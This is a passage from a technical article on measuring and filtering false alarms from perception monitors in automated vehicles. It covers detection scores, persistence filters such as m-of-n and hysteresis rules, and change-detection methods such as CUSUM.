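Its treatment of alarms that narrowly miss a hazard is less suitable for a safety monitor, because an alarm just after a hazard gets the same credit as one just before it. In a case study with three anomalies, a detector that never overlapped any of them scored 0.46, while one that fully captured one of them scored 0.34. Li and colleagues consider the first detector's nearby signals valuable, but any that came after a hazard could not have helped a car avoid it.

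The false-alarm score also does not reliably reflect the number of interruptions. It includes a factor meant to penalise scattered alarms, based on the entropy of the frames they occupy. But if alarms occupy k of the n frames in a zone, the published formula gives an entropy of log k ÷ log n, wherever those frames are. Thirty one-frame alarms in a zone therefore get the same penalty as one 30-frame alarm. In one of the paper's examples, DQE does fall from 0.68 to 0.54 when false alarms are more scattered, perhaps because they fall into more hazards' zones.

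DQE and affiliation also need at least one hazard to define their zones, so they give no result for an hour of hazard-free driving, which is the best data for measuring false alarms per hour.

### Which properties the scores satisfy

Wagner and colleagues wrote down nine properties that a good score should have and checked 37 existing scores against them. Eight of the properties require a better score for a detector that, with certain other features held equal,

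- catches an anomaly that the other misses
- raises fewer redundant alarms during an anomaly
- has fewer false-alarm frames
- raises fewer separate false alarms
- has no false alarm where the other has one
- covers more of an anomaly
- raises its first alarm earlier
- covers earlier frames of an anomaly instead of later ones.

The ninth requires that moving a false alarm within the same anomaly-free stretch make no difference.

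They proved that none of the 37 scores satisfies all nine properties. Point-adjusted F1 satisfies three, range-based recall four, range-based F1 one, and affiliation F1 none. No score satisfies the property on redundant alarms or the one on separate false alarms, the two most directly related to interruptions. The analysis did not include DQE, which came later.

A score fails a property if there is a single counterexample, so a failure does not show that the score usually ranks detectors badly. Some failures also depend on definitions. Wagner and colleagues, for example, count the part of an alarm that continues after an anomaly as a false alarm in the normal stretch that follows. Suppose one detector has two alarms that run slightly past real anomalies into the same normal stretch, while another has one unrelated false alarm there. Under their basic rule, the second detector should score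 higher. Segment-wise scoring ranks the first higher because both of its alarms match anomalies, and a passenger might well agree with that ranking.

The delay-limited scores do not satisfy the first property because they give no credit for catching an anomaly late, but this is a strength if late alarms are useless. The paper assumes that every label is correct, which is hard to guarantee when annotators mark frames only twice a second.

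Wagner and colleagues then built LARM, a score that satisfies all nine properties. It averages a value of at most 1 over the anomalies and subtracts at least 2 for each false alarm. Any monitor with a false alarm therefore scores below a monitor that never raises an alarm, which scores 0. The 30-frame example scores about −6.7.

A second version, ALARM, lets the analyst choose how many false alarms one detection is worth. With the default of two, the example scores −0.5, still below the silent monitor's score. With five, it scores 0.2. The analyst therefore has to decide how to weigh missed hazards against interruptions, because the proofs don't determine that trade-off.

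### Measures that keep time visible

The simplest measure of lateness is the average time from the start of a hazard to the first alarm. In the example, the alarm on the first hazard comes 5 frames late, or 0.5 seconds at 10 frames per second. The second hazard never gets an alarm, so the average leaves it out and stays at 0.5 seconds. This means a monitor's average delay can improve when it misses hazards it would otherwise have caught late.

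Mao, Yang and Dally proposed a related measure for video object detection in 2019, called average delay. It counts the frames between an object's first appearance and its first detection, and compares detectors at similar levels of false detections. They found that many methods for speeding up video detection delayed first detections substantially but left average precision, the standard accuracy score, almost unchanged. Average precision pools detections from all frames, so missing a few frames at the start of each object's appearance has little effect on it.

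The nuScenes tracking benchmark includes two measures in seconds. Track initialization duration is the time from an object's first appearance until the tracker first finds it. Longest gap duration is the longest stretch for which the tracker loses the object. If the tracker never finds an object, both measures use the object's whole time in view. The benchmark then averages each measure over objects.

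The same calculations work for alarms. In the example, the first hazard has an initialization time of 0.5 seconds. The monitor misses the second hazard entirely, so its initialization time is its full duration of two frames, or 0.2 seconds. The average is 0.35 seconds. Including missed hazards this way is better than leaving them out, but a short hazard with no alarm still scores better than a long one with a late alarm.

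Longest gap duration is close to the measure the stopped-car case needs, since 14 consecutive misses, or 1.4 seconds, lead to a crash there. But averaging it across objects can hide dangerous gaps. If 99 objects have a longest gap of 0.2 seconds and one has a longest gap of 5 seconds, the average is about 0.25 seconds. The share of objects with a gap of at least 1.4 seconds, here 1%, is more informative because it counts the dangerous gap.

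For alarms, the equivalent is the share of all hazards, including missed ones, that had an alarm within 0.5 seconds, 1 second, 2 seconds and so on. A reader can then look up the episode miss rate for any deadline.

### Choosing a measure

For uses where people have to check every alarm, Yang and colleagues recommend a score that divides the recording into fixed windows and counts at most one false alarm per window. In their example, three false-alarm frames count once if they fall in the same window and three times if they fall in separate windows. This score comes closer than a frame count to the number of interruptions, but with one-second windows it still counts a 3-second alarm at least three times.

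The list of episodes already contains the most important counts for a perception monitor, so there is little reason to replace them with an F1 score. The other measures are useful for narrower questions.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often does the vehicle react for no reason? | False alarms per hour, with g, m and the tolerance stated |
| For how much hazard-free time is the alarm on? | Per-frame false-alarm rate |
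| How many hazards get no alarm in time? | Episode miss rate |
| How late are the alarms? | Share of hazards with an alarm within each delay |
| How long does perception lose an object? | Share of objects with a gap longer than the dangerous length |
| How many alarms does one hazard cause? | Redundant alarms per hazard |
| How much of each hazard does the alarm cover? | Range-based recall |
| Are alarms near hazards whose labels are imprecise? | Affiliation or DQE, beside the score of a random detector |
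| Which model separates hazards from normal frames better, before anyone sets a threshold? | VUS-PR |

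## Consecutive-frame, m-of-n and hysteresis filters

Rules that merge or drop alarms after a test change only the count. If a vehicle applies the same rules to the live signal, they also change when it reacts. A rule applied live is a persistence filter. It turns the raw signal, which is the monitor's output for each frame, into the alarm that reaches the controls or the operator.

Engineers also call this debouncing. In chemical plants and power stations, where most of the theory of these filters comes from, they call the filter a delay timer. Tulsyan, Alrowaie and Gopaluni (2017), in *Design and Assessment of Delay Timer Alarm Systems for Nonlinear Chemical Processes*, compare the timer to a person who waits briefly before reacting to something unusual. Plants have a strong reason to filter alarms, because operators can receive a great many at once. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment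 and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, recounts that two operators at a refinery in Milford Haven faced 275 alarms in the ten minutes before an explosion in 1994.

### The rules

| Rule | What it stores | The alarm switches on when | The alarm switches off when |
|---|---|---|---|
| n in a row | Length of the current run of "on" frames | the run reaches n frames | the raw signal is off for one frame |
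| m of n | The last n raw verdicts | at least m of them are "on" | fewer than m are "on" |
| Off-delay | Length of the current run of "off" frames | the raw signal is on | the raw signal has been off for k frames in a row |
| Deadband | Whether the alarm is on | the monitor's score rises above a high threshold | the score falls below a lower threshold |
| Latch | Whether the alarm is on | the raw signal is on | a person or a supervising program resets it |

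Developers often combine these rules. The following algorithm requires n frames in a row to switch on and k frames in a row to switch off, and needs only one counter:

```
at each frame:
    if the raw signal disagrees with the alarm: count = count + 1
    otherwise:                                  count = 0
    limit = n if the alarm is off, k if it is on
    if count = limit: switch the alarm, count = 0
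```

An alarm rule has hysteresis when switching off takes more than failing the test for switching on. A deadband does this with two score thresholds. *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2026) uses two counts instead. Its alarm switches on when enough of the frames in a window of about 0.4 seconds look like a robbery, and switches off only when the number falls to a second, lower limit. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025), on detecting plugs of liquid in pipes, adds the option of suppressing new alerts for a fixed number of samples after an alert.

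M-of-n rules date back to at least 1956, when, according to Adnan, the Western Electric Company proposed tests of this kind for production lines. The tests flag a process if two of three successive measurements lie more than two standard deviations from the mean on the same side, or if four of five lie more than one standard deviation away.

### The run counter as a Markov chain

Suppose that the raw signal is on in each hazard-free frame with probability p, independently of other frames. With a 3-in-a-row rule, the counter can stand at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Each "on" frame moves it up by one (or keeps it at 3), and each "off" frame sends it back to 0. The next value depends only on the current value and the new frame, so the counter is a Markov chain. Over a long time, it spends these shares of frames in each state:

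| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (alarm on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frames | 1 − p | p(1 − p) | p²(1 − p) | p³ |

A new alarm begins when the counter goes from 2 to 3. For a rule with n frames, this gives

per-frame false-alarm rate after the filter = p^n

new false alarms per frame = (1 − p) × p^n.

*Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses the same power law to tune a robot fault detector, assuming errors are approximately independent.

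The same chain describes a hazard if p is replaced by d, the chance that the raw signal is on in a hazard frame. In a long hazard, the filtered alarm is on for a share d^n of the frames, so the per-frame miss rate is 1 − d^n. With d = 0.9, the raw signal misses 10% of hazard frames, a 3-in-a-row rule misses 27%, and a 5-in-a-row rule misses 41%. The filtered rates are higher because one missed frame clears the alarm and restarts the count.

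An off-delay largely repairs this. Adnan, Izadi and Chen (2011), in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, analyse a chain with n frames to switch on and k to switch off, and Adnan later derives its miss rate in a long hazard. With q = 1 − d, it is

q^k × A ÷ (q^k × A + d^n × B),

where A = 1 + d + … + d^(n − 1) and B = 1 + q + … + q^(k − 1). With d = 0.9 and three frames in each direction, the miss rate falls to 0.3%. This is a long-run share, which leaves out the wait at the start of the hazard.

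### The wait for an alarm

Let W(n) be the expected number of hazard frames until the raw signal has been on n times in a row. To get there, the counter must first reach n − 1, which takes W(n − 1) frames on average. One more frame then either completes the run, with probability d, or sends the counter back to zero. Therefore

W(n) = W(n − 1) + 1 + (1 − d) × W(n),

which rearranges to W(n) = (W(n − 1) + 1) ÷ d. Starting from W(0) = 0, this gives 1/d for one frame, 1/d + 1/d² for two, and in general

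W(n) = (1 − d^n) ÷ ((1 − d) × d^n).

With d = 0.9, the expected wait is 3.7 frames for n = 3 and 6.9 frames for n = 5. Wang and Chen (2014), in *Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation*, use the same formula for the average alarm delay, counting the first hazard frame as 1. Adnan and colleagues count that frame as 0, so their delays are one frame shorter.

The wait grows quickly if detections flicker, because every gap restarts the count. An m-of-n rule tolerates gaps. The table gives the expected wait in frames when the filter starts with no "on" frames in memory.

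| Chance of detection per frame | 3 in a row | 5 in a row | 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.7 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 6.4 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 14 | 62 | 7.3 |

The 3-of-5 rule lets through more false alarms than the 3-in-a-row rule, because three "on" frames can complete it in six patterns. It also needs a larger Markov chain, with ten alarm-off states instead of three, because its states must record where in the window the earlier detections fell. Adnan found no general formula for m-of-n rules and gives an algorithm that builds the chain and merges equivalent states.

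These waits are for independent misses. If the raw signal still misses 10% of hazard frames, but in runs that average 10 frames, the expected wait for 3 in a row rises only from 3.7 to 4.3 frames. However, the average now combines two very different outcomes. About 88% of hazards get their alarm on the third frame, up from 73% with independent misses, while a hazard that begins with a miss waits about 13 frames on average.

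A filter can also bypass the count when a single reading is extreme. Zang, Yang and Huang (2015), in *Design and Analysis of Improved Alarm Delay-Timers*, add a second threshold, so high that normal readings almost never reach it, and raise the alarm as soon as a reading exceeds it. In their simulated example, 84% of abnormal readings exceed the ordinary threshold and 7% exceed the high one. For a rule that requires three consecutive readings above the ordinary threshold, those shares imply an expected wait of 4.3 samples without the bypass and 3.8 with it. Zang and colleagues report a proportionally larger improvement, from 1.1 samples to 0.7. Those figures are doubtful, because a three-sample rule can hardly average less than two samples of delay, even if the first abnormal sample counts as zero. The bypass helps most when a serious failure produces an extreme score, and it does not help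 when a pedestrian produces almost no response in the network.

### Flicker and lasting false alarms

In the one-hour example, a 1% per-frame false-alarm rate over 36,000 frames meant 356 false alarms with independent frames and 12 with 30-frame alarms.

With independent frames, a 3-in-a-row rule leaves 36,000 × 0.99 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.04 false alarms per hour, or one every 28 hours.

With lasting alarms, the counter starts in the same way, but after the first "on" frame, each further one has probability 1 − b instead of p, where b is the exit probability of the two-state chain. A burst therefore reaches n frames with probability (1 − b)^(n − 1), and

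false alarms per hour after the filter = false alarms per hour before it × (1 − b)^(n − 1).

For b = 1/30 and n = 3, the result is 12 × (29/30)² ≈ 11.2. The filter removes 7% of these false alarms, compared with 99.99% of the independent ones.

A longer filter can still work, but it delays the alarm. Cutting false alarms by a factor of F requires n − 1 to be at least ln F ÷ −ln(1 − b), which is roughly the mean burst length times ln F. A tenfold cut needs 69 frames (6.9 seconds), and a hundredfold cut needs 137 frames (13.7 seconds).

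| Filter | False alarms per hour, independent frames | False alarms per hour, 30-frame bursts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 12 |
| 3 in a row | 0.04 | 11.2 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.2 | 11.2 |
| 69 in a row | practically 0 | 1.2 |

An n-in-a-row rule keeps exactly the bursts that last at least n frames, so a developer can read its effect from the histogram of burst lengths without assuming any model. The ten-hour log described earlier had 90 false alarms that lasted one frame and 30 that lasted 117 frames. A 2-frame rule would cut its false alarms from 12 per hour to 3. Lengthening the rule further would remove no more of them until it required 118 frames, or nearly 12 seconds.

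The filter also suppresses the alarm for any hazard shorter than n frames, so a 69-frame rule misses every two-second hazard, however reliably the monitor detects it. Suppose that hazard lengths are also geometrically distributed, with a mean of 10 seconds, and that the raw signal is on throughout each hazard. The 69-frame rule then misses half of the hazards while cutting false alarms tenfold. If real and false alarms had the same distribution of lengths, it would remove 90% of both. A persistence filter distinguishes real from false alarms only by duration, so it helps to the extent that real alarms last longer.

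Even a short filter can delay an alarm too long. In the highway simulations described earlier, the car braked late when perception lost the vehicle ahead for just over 0.4 seconds. A monitor with a one-second filter would give no warning of many such gaps.

Real detections that flicker also rarely produce a long unbroken run. With a 90% chance of detection per frame and independent misses, the expected wait for 69 in a row is about 14,000 frames, or 24 minutes. Requiring 69 of the last 85 frames reduces the expected wait to about 77 frames. It also keeps the tenfold cut, because an unbroken false alarm must still last 69 frames to pass. An m-of-n rule is therefore usually better for long filters.

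### Rules that keep the alarm on

An off-delay merges alarms that are close together, which lowers the count but increases the total time the alarm is on. With independent frames, a 20-frame off-delay reduces the 356 false alarms per hour only to 294. The alarm stays on if any of the last 20 frames was on, so it is on 18% of the time instead of 1%. With 30-frame bursts, the count hardly changes, since few bursts come within two seconds of each other.

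A deadband is useful when the score hovers around the threshold. If the score fluctuates independently from frame to frame, with a normal distribution centred on the threshold, a single threshold produces 9,000 new alarms per hour. Clearing the alarm only when the score falls two standard deviations below the threshold reduces this to about 780. But if the score normally stays far below the threshold and exceeds it in only 1% of frames, a deadband that reaches down to the average score leaves 353 of the 356 alarms, because they were already separate spikes with quiet frames between them.

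Adnan and colleagues model an alarm with a deadband as a two-state chain. The entry probability is the chance that the score exceeds the high threshold, and the exit probability is the chance that it falls below the low one. The alarm therefore lasts for several frames even if the scores are independent, so persistent alarms in a log do not prove that the underlying errors persist.

A latch takes this furthest by keeping the alarm on until someone resets it. Suppose that each of the monitor's 3-second false alarms stays on until a remote operator has spent two minutes checking it. No new alarm can begin while one is on, so alarms come about every seven minutes instead of every five. Their number falls from 12 to about 9 per hour, but the total time with the alarm on rises from 36 seconds to 17 minutes per hour. A latch makes sense if clearing an alarm wrongly would be dangerous, for example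 if the car might drive off towards an obstacle it has again stopped detecting. The latch should come after the filter that removes flicker, or a single bad frame will stop the car until someone resets the alarm.

### Filters in series

*POSE.R* (2019), on networks of sensors that follow moving targets, describes a common tracker rule in which a sensor node confirms a target after M of N consecutive measurements match it, and drops a confirmed target only after M consecutive measurements fail to match. A vehicle rarely has only one filter. *Error handling and Diagnostic event management DEM* (2022), a blog post on the AUTOSAR standard for car software, describes up to three layers of filtering for fault reports. One filter may debounce the signal, another may debounce the fault event derived from it, and a counter may then confirm the fault after repeated detections.

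If each stage requires a run of consecutive frames, the delays add up. The first stage switches on at frame n₁ of a burst, which is frame 1 for the second stage. Two stages therefore act like a single rule that requires n₁ + n₂ − 1 consecutive frames, and three act like one that requires n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2.

In the stopped-car case, this can use up the available time. The tracker keeps a lost car on its list until the ninth consecutive miss, and 14 consecutive misses lead to a crash in the worst case. Suppose a monitor compares the tracker's list with a second sensor and raises an alarm after 3 frames of disagreement, and a supervisor program brakes once the alarm has lasted 5 frames. The car brakes on missed frame 9 + 3 + 5 − 2 = 15, which is too late. If the monitor reads the detector's output before it reaches the tracker, the same two filters trigger braking on missed frame 7.

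The delay is harder to see when stages run at different speeds. A supervisor that checks the alarm twice a second and requires three positive checks in a row adds between 1 and 1.5 seconds, although its setting is also "3". No single component's settings show the total delay, so a developer has to measure it by injecting a perception failure and timing the final response.

The order of the filters also matters. A 10-frame off-delay placed before a 5-in-a-row rule stretches every one-frame alarm to 10 frames, so all of them pass the rule. With independent frames and a 1% false-alarm rate, that leaves about 326 false alarms per hour. If the 5-in-a-row rule came first, it would remove nearly all of them. A monitor that uses a sliding window of four frames can cause the same problem. A 3-in-a-row rule after it may remove nothing, because one unusual frame can affect four outputs.

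### Results from plants, aircraft, hospitals and cameras

Engineers say an industrial alarm is chattering when it repeatedly switches on and off without anyone responding. Wang and Chen cite an estimate that chattering accounts for about half of all alarms. They studied two cases at a power station in Shandong, with readings once a second.

In the first case, the alarm went off when temperatures in a generator's outlet pipes differed by more than 8 degrees. It went off 1,117 times in 24 hours, each time for less than 6 seconds. A 6-sample timer would remove all of these alarms.

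The second case was a water level that oscillated around its limit and caused 244 alarms in a day. The level was above the limit most of the time, so the useful change was to bridge the gaps between alarms. A fixed 20-second timer would have left 143 alarms. Wang and Chen instead lengthened the timer when the gaps became regular, up to a maximum set by the acceptable delay, and reduced the number to 28. The high water level still triggered alarms, but they were fewer and longer.

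Designers often choose a timer by calculation, usually assuming that samples are independent. Tulsyan and colleagues point out that real plant signals are correlated, especially when a controller feeds measurements back into the process. Adnan's thesis can be used to judge how much this matters. For a flow measurement at an oil-sands plant, sampled every second, he calculated error rates from the share of readings above the threshold. With five samples required both to raise and to clear the alarm, he predicted false alarms in 0.02% of samples. In a later case study, he applied three timers to recorded data for the same measurement, with a slightly lower threshold and immediate clearing.

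| Rule | False-alarm rate per sample | Miss rate per sample | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 4.65% | 15.6% | 4 s |
| 4 of 5 | 2.52% | 19.1% | 5 s |
| 5 in a row | 1.23% | 24.1% | 6 s |

The threshold in the table is one standard deviation above the normal mean. If the readings are roughly normally distributed, about 16% of them exceed it. If the samples were also independent, an alarm that requires five in a row would be on 0.16^5, or 0.01%, of the time. The recorded rate is more than 100 times higher, probably because excursions in the flow persist across samples. The comparison between the rules still holds. Adnan also found in simulations that m-of-n rules are less sensitive to small changes in the threshold.

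A calculation for aircraft has the same weakness. *Hardware Fingerprinting for the ARINC 429 Avionic Bus* (2020) describes a detector that checks the electrical signature of each message for signs of an impostor. A "suspicion counter" goes up after each suspicious message and down after each normal one, much like a CUSUM detector. In the paper's Markov model, even a detector that wrongly flags 40% of messages has practically no false alarms in a 10-hour flight if the counter must reach 50. With a limit of 100 and a detector that flags only 60% of the impostor's messages, the alarm comes within 2 seconds with 99.999% probability. But if a change in temperature made a genuine device look suspicious for several minutes, nearly every message would raise the counter, and it would reach the limit almost as quickly as in a real attack.

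Hospitals have some of the best data on how long alarms last. Pierson (2009), in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, summarises a study in which Görges and colleagues spent 200 hours in intensive-care patients' rooms and logged 1,214 alarms. Staff acted on only 23% within five minutes. Görges and colleagues calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed 51% of the other alarms, and a 19-second delay 67%.

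Reducing the number of alarms further requires a much longer delay. Of all the alarms, 45% lasted less than 15 seconds, 74% less than 30 seconds and 89% less than a minute, so a ninefold cut would have required a delay of about a minute. These shares are close to those of a geometric distribution with the same median of 17 seconds, so the two-state chain fits fairly well up to one minute. It does not fit the longest alarms, one of which lasted more than 17 minutes.

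*Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* (Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully, 2016) simulated low-oxygen alarms on 44,900 hours of data from 962 patient records. With an alarm threshold of 90% oxygen saturation and a 15-second delay, 70.7% of alarms ended within a minute of the initial drop, so a 60-second delay would have left about three alarms in ten. Patient movement causes some short drops, but others may be real, and the study did not label which alarms were false.

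Lansdowne and colleagues also found that a lower oxygen threshold and a longer delay concentrated the remaining alarms in fewer patients. The top 10% of records accounted for 57.4% of the overall alarm rate at the initial settings, and for 81.6% with a threshold of 84% and a 45-second delay. Both settings changed at once, so the delay alone may not explain the shift. For a fleet of cars, the equivalent would be a filter that removes all alarms from most drives, so that most of the remaining alarms come from a few drives with fog or poor calibration.

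The benefit of a delay also depends on how often the sensor measures. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that an extra 10 seconds might remove up to 42% of low-oxygen alarms and 55% of slow-heartbeat alarms, but only 11% of low-blood-pressure alarms. This is probably because a cuff takes blood pressure at intervals, and its last reading usually stands until the next one. Counting the same reading again adds no evidence. A 3-in-a-row rule has the same problem if the monitor runs at 30 frames per second on a lidar that delivers 10 scans per second, because it may count one scan three times.

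Results from cameras vary widely. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that false alarms for fire fell from 52% to 4%, mainly because the system requires a detection to persist in the same place over several consecutive frames. The size of the drop suggests that most false detections were brief, although the percentages do not show how many false alarms remain per hour.

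The lidar monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues improved much less with additional frames. With the threshold set to catch 95% of error frames, extending its input from one frame to eight lowered the per-frame false-alarm rate only from 0.826 to 0.774. This is only indirect evidence about persistence filters, because the monitor learns how to combine frames instead of counting verdicts. But it suggests that most of the monitor's false alarms are not the single-frame flicker that a short filter can remove.

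## Detectors that accumulate evidence over time

A persistence filter counts all "on" frames equally, whether the monitor's score was barely or far above the threshold, and ignores scores just below the threshold. A detector that adds up the scores uses this extra information, so it can often raise an alarm sooner at the same false-alarm rate.

### From the moving average to CUSUM

Suppose a monitor's score is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a hazard raises the mean to 1. If frames are independent, a single-frame threshold of about 4.03 gives one false alarm per hour at 10 frames per second. But only 0.12% of hazard frames exceed that threshold, so the average wait for an alarm is about 820 frames, or 82 seconds.

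Averaging reduces the noise. The mean of the last 16 scores has a standard deviation of only 0.25, so a shift of 1 stands out four times as clearly. The difficulty is choosing the window. A short window leaves too much noise to detect a weak hazard, while a long one reacts slowly, because most of its frames at first come from before the hazard. A common variant, the exponentially weighted moving average, lets old frames fade gradually:

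new average = λ × new score + (1 − λ) × old average.

The choice of λ, between 0 and 1, involves the same compromise.

These methods come from factory quality control. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, recount that Shewhart's original control charts used only the current measurement, and that Page then proposed using past measurements too, through either a moving average or a cumulative sum. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, needs no fixed window. At each frame, the detector

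1. computes the log-likelihood ratio ℓ, the natural logarithm of how probable the score is during a hazard divided by how probable it is without one
2. adds ℓ to a running total
3. resets the total to zero if it is negative
4. raises an alarm if the total is at least h.

The first three steps amount to

W = max(0, previous W + ℓ).

For the two normal distributions above, ℓ is the score minus 0.5. In this example, the hazard begins at frame 4 and h is 3.

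| Frame | Score | ℓ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | +1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.5 | +1.0 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 1.6 | +1.1 | 3.3 (alarm) |

No single score is unusual, but four in a row are enough to raise an alarm. ℓ averages −0.5 when there is no hazard, so the total stays near zero, and +0.5 during a hazard, so the total climbs. Without the reset, a long quiet stretch would build up a negative total that a later hazard would have to offset before the detector could raise an alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows that the total always equals the largest sum of ℓ over any stretch ending at the current frame, so the window automatically extends back to the most likely start of the hazard.

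CUSUM also works with on/off verdicts, where it becomes a weighted version of a counting rule. If the raw signal is on in 1% of hazard-free frames and 90% of hazard frames, each "on" frame adds ln(0.9 ÷ 0.01) = 4.5 and each "off" frame subtracts ln(0.99 ÷ 0.1) = 2.3.

The rule determines when an alarm starts but not when it ends. If the total keeps growing through a 10-second hazard, it reaches about 50 and takes another 10 seconds to fall back to zero. Developers therefore need to cap the total or reset it after an alarm.

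### Mean time to false alarm and worst-case delay

The mean time to false alarm is the average number of frames until the first alarm when no hazard occurs. If the detector restarts from zero after each alarm, a mean of 36,000 frames gives one false alarm per hour at 10 frames per second.

The delay depends on the total at the moment the hazard begins. Lorden's worst-case delay is the average delay for the least favourable starting time and the least favourable scores before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a total of zero, so a developer can measure this delay by starting every simulated hazard in the first frame, before any evidence has accumulated.

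Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay of all detectors with at least a given mean time to false alarm. The proof assumes that scores are independent from frame to frame, that their distributions with and without a hazard are known, and that the change is permanent. A perception monitor rarely meets any of these conditions.

The result also depends on the criterion. Xie and colleagues note that the single-frame threshold is optimal if the only goal is to catch the hazard in its first frame. When the criterion is average delay, alarms that come after the deadline also get some credit.

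### What a lower false-alarm rate costs in delay

The average of ℓ over hazard frames is the information per frame, D. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measure it in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The total climbs by about D per frame, so it takes about h ÷ D frames to reach the threshold. Setting h to ln T guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least T frames, which gives the approximate rule

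delay ≈ ln T ÷ D.

In the example, D is 0.5 nats per frame. Limiting false alarms to one per hour requires a delay of ln 36,000 ÷ 0.5, or about 21 frames, and limiting them to one every ten hours requires about 26. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds only 4.6 frames of delay, slightly less than half a second.

The rule is most accurate when T is large and each frame is informative. For normally distributed scores, a closer approximation is (ln(T × D) − 1) ÷ D. The table compares the two, with delays in frames.

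| Shift during a hazard, in standard deviations | D (nats) | Rule, one false alarm per hour | Rule, one in ten hours | Closer value, one per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 21 | 26 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 84 | 102 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 2,100 | 2,560 | 840 |

Halving the shift cuts the information to a quarter, so improving a weak monitor's score reduces the delay far more than adjusting its threshold.

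A detection delay can mislead when it is reported without the false-alarm rate, as an example from Xie and colleagues shows. In one simulated sequence with a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm after only 60 samples. But that threshold allows a false alarm about every 1,000 samples, or about every 100 seconds at 10 frames per second. With a threshold of 1, CUSUM would have raised a false alarm at sample 112 of the same sequence.

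### Correlated frames

If neighbouring scores are positively correlated, each new frame partly repeats the last one and so adds less information. CUSUM can allow for this by computing ℓ from the probability of each score given all earlier scores. Xie and colleagues give the delay as ln T ÷ I, where I is the long-run average of this adjusted ℓ in hazard frames.

Suppose that the noise in each frame is φ times the previous noise plus a fresh random part, and that a hazard gradually raises the mean score by one standard deviation. Then

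I = 0.5 × (1 − φ) ÷ (1 + φ).

| Correlation φ | Information per frame (nats) | Rule, one false alarm per hour | Closer value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 21 frames | 18 frames |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 63 frames | 46 frames |
| 0.9 | 0.026 | 400 frames | 220 frames |

At φ = 0.9, the detector needs more than 20 seconds to detect a hazard that it would detect in two seconds if the frames were independent. A sudden jump in the score is easier to detect because the first hazard frame differs clearly from the frame before it.

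Ignoring the correlation can raise the false-alarm rate. In the example with independent frames, a threshold of about 8.6 gives one false alarm per hour. If φ is actually 0.5 and the developer keeps both that threshold and the unadjusted ℓ, a rough calculation gives more than one false alarm per minute.

Published experiments found the same problem. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) applied a CUSUM test to complete recordings, with a threshold that gives 5% false positives on independent data. The false-positive rate rose substantially as correlation in the data increased. A higher threshold controlled this rate, but the paper warns that it is likely to make the test miss more real changes. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) tested a detector that sums recent readings. With correlated data and no correction,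 it always raised an alarm.

The sensor-network paper tried two remedies. One scales the scores by their long-run variance, which includes the correlation. The other predicts each score from earlier ones and monitors only the prediction errors, and the paper recommends it when the correlation is strong. A developer can also set the threshold by running long simulations, as Porter and colleagues did for attack detectors.

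The main alternative to CUSUM is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence for every possible starting time instead of using only the most likely one. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) simulated both on correlated data with known parameters and found CUSUM slightly better throughout. The difference is small enough that the quality of the correlation model probably matters more than the choice of detector.

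Accumulation does not help against long false alarms with a steady cause. If glare raises the score by one standard deviation for three seconds, it adds about 15 to the total, well above the threshold of 10.5 that the simple rule sets for one false alarm per hour. CUSUM would therefore still raise most of the 12 three-second false alarms in the one-hour example if their scores looked like those of a hazard.

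The hazard-free data must therefore include glare, fog and other harmless disturbances in realistic proportions. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on detecting failures of robot-control networks, estimates the normal mean and spread for its CUSUM from 50 successful runs. Those runs may contain thousands of scores but few examples of any rare, lasting disturbance.

### Bounding the chance of any false alarm in a run

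CUSUM controls the average time between false alarms. An anytime-valid test instead limits the chance of any false alarm during a run, however long the run lasts and whenever someone chooses to stop it.

The usual construction resembles a series of bets. The evidence M starts at 1, and the test multiplies it at each frame by a factor that cannot be negative. Without a hazard, the expected value of the factor, given everything observed so far, must be at most 1. Mathematicians call the resulting sequence a test supermartingale. Ville's inequality then gives

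chance that M ever reaches 1 ÷ α ≤ α.

This is because nobody can expect to profit from bets that are fair or worse. A gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 100 has an expected final sum of at most 1, so the chance of reaching 100 is at most 1%.

If both score distributions are known and frames are independent, the likelihood ratio is a valid factor. The logarithm of M is then the CUSUM total without the reset, and the threshold for a 1% limit is ln 100, or 4.6. But without the reset, the total keeps falling during hazard-free driving. In the example with 0.5 nats per frame, it falls to about −300 after one hazard-free minute, and a hazard would then take another minute to raise it to the threshold.

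Restarting the test avoids the deficit but changes the guarantee. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) start a new test at every frame and combine the evidence from all of them. Summing the evidence gives a version of Shiryaev–Roberts, and taking the largest value gives a version of CUSUM, as *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) explains.

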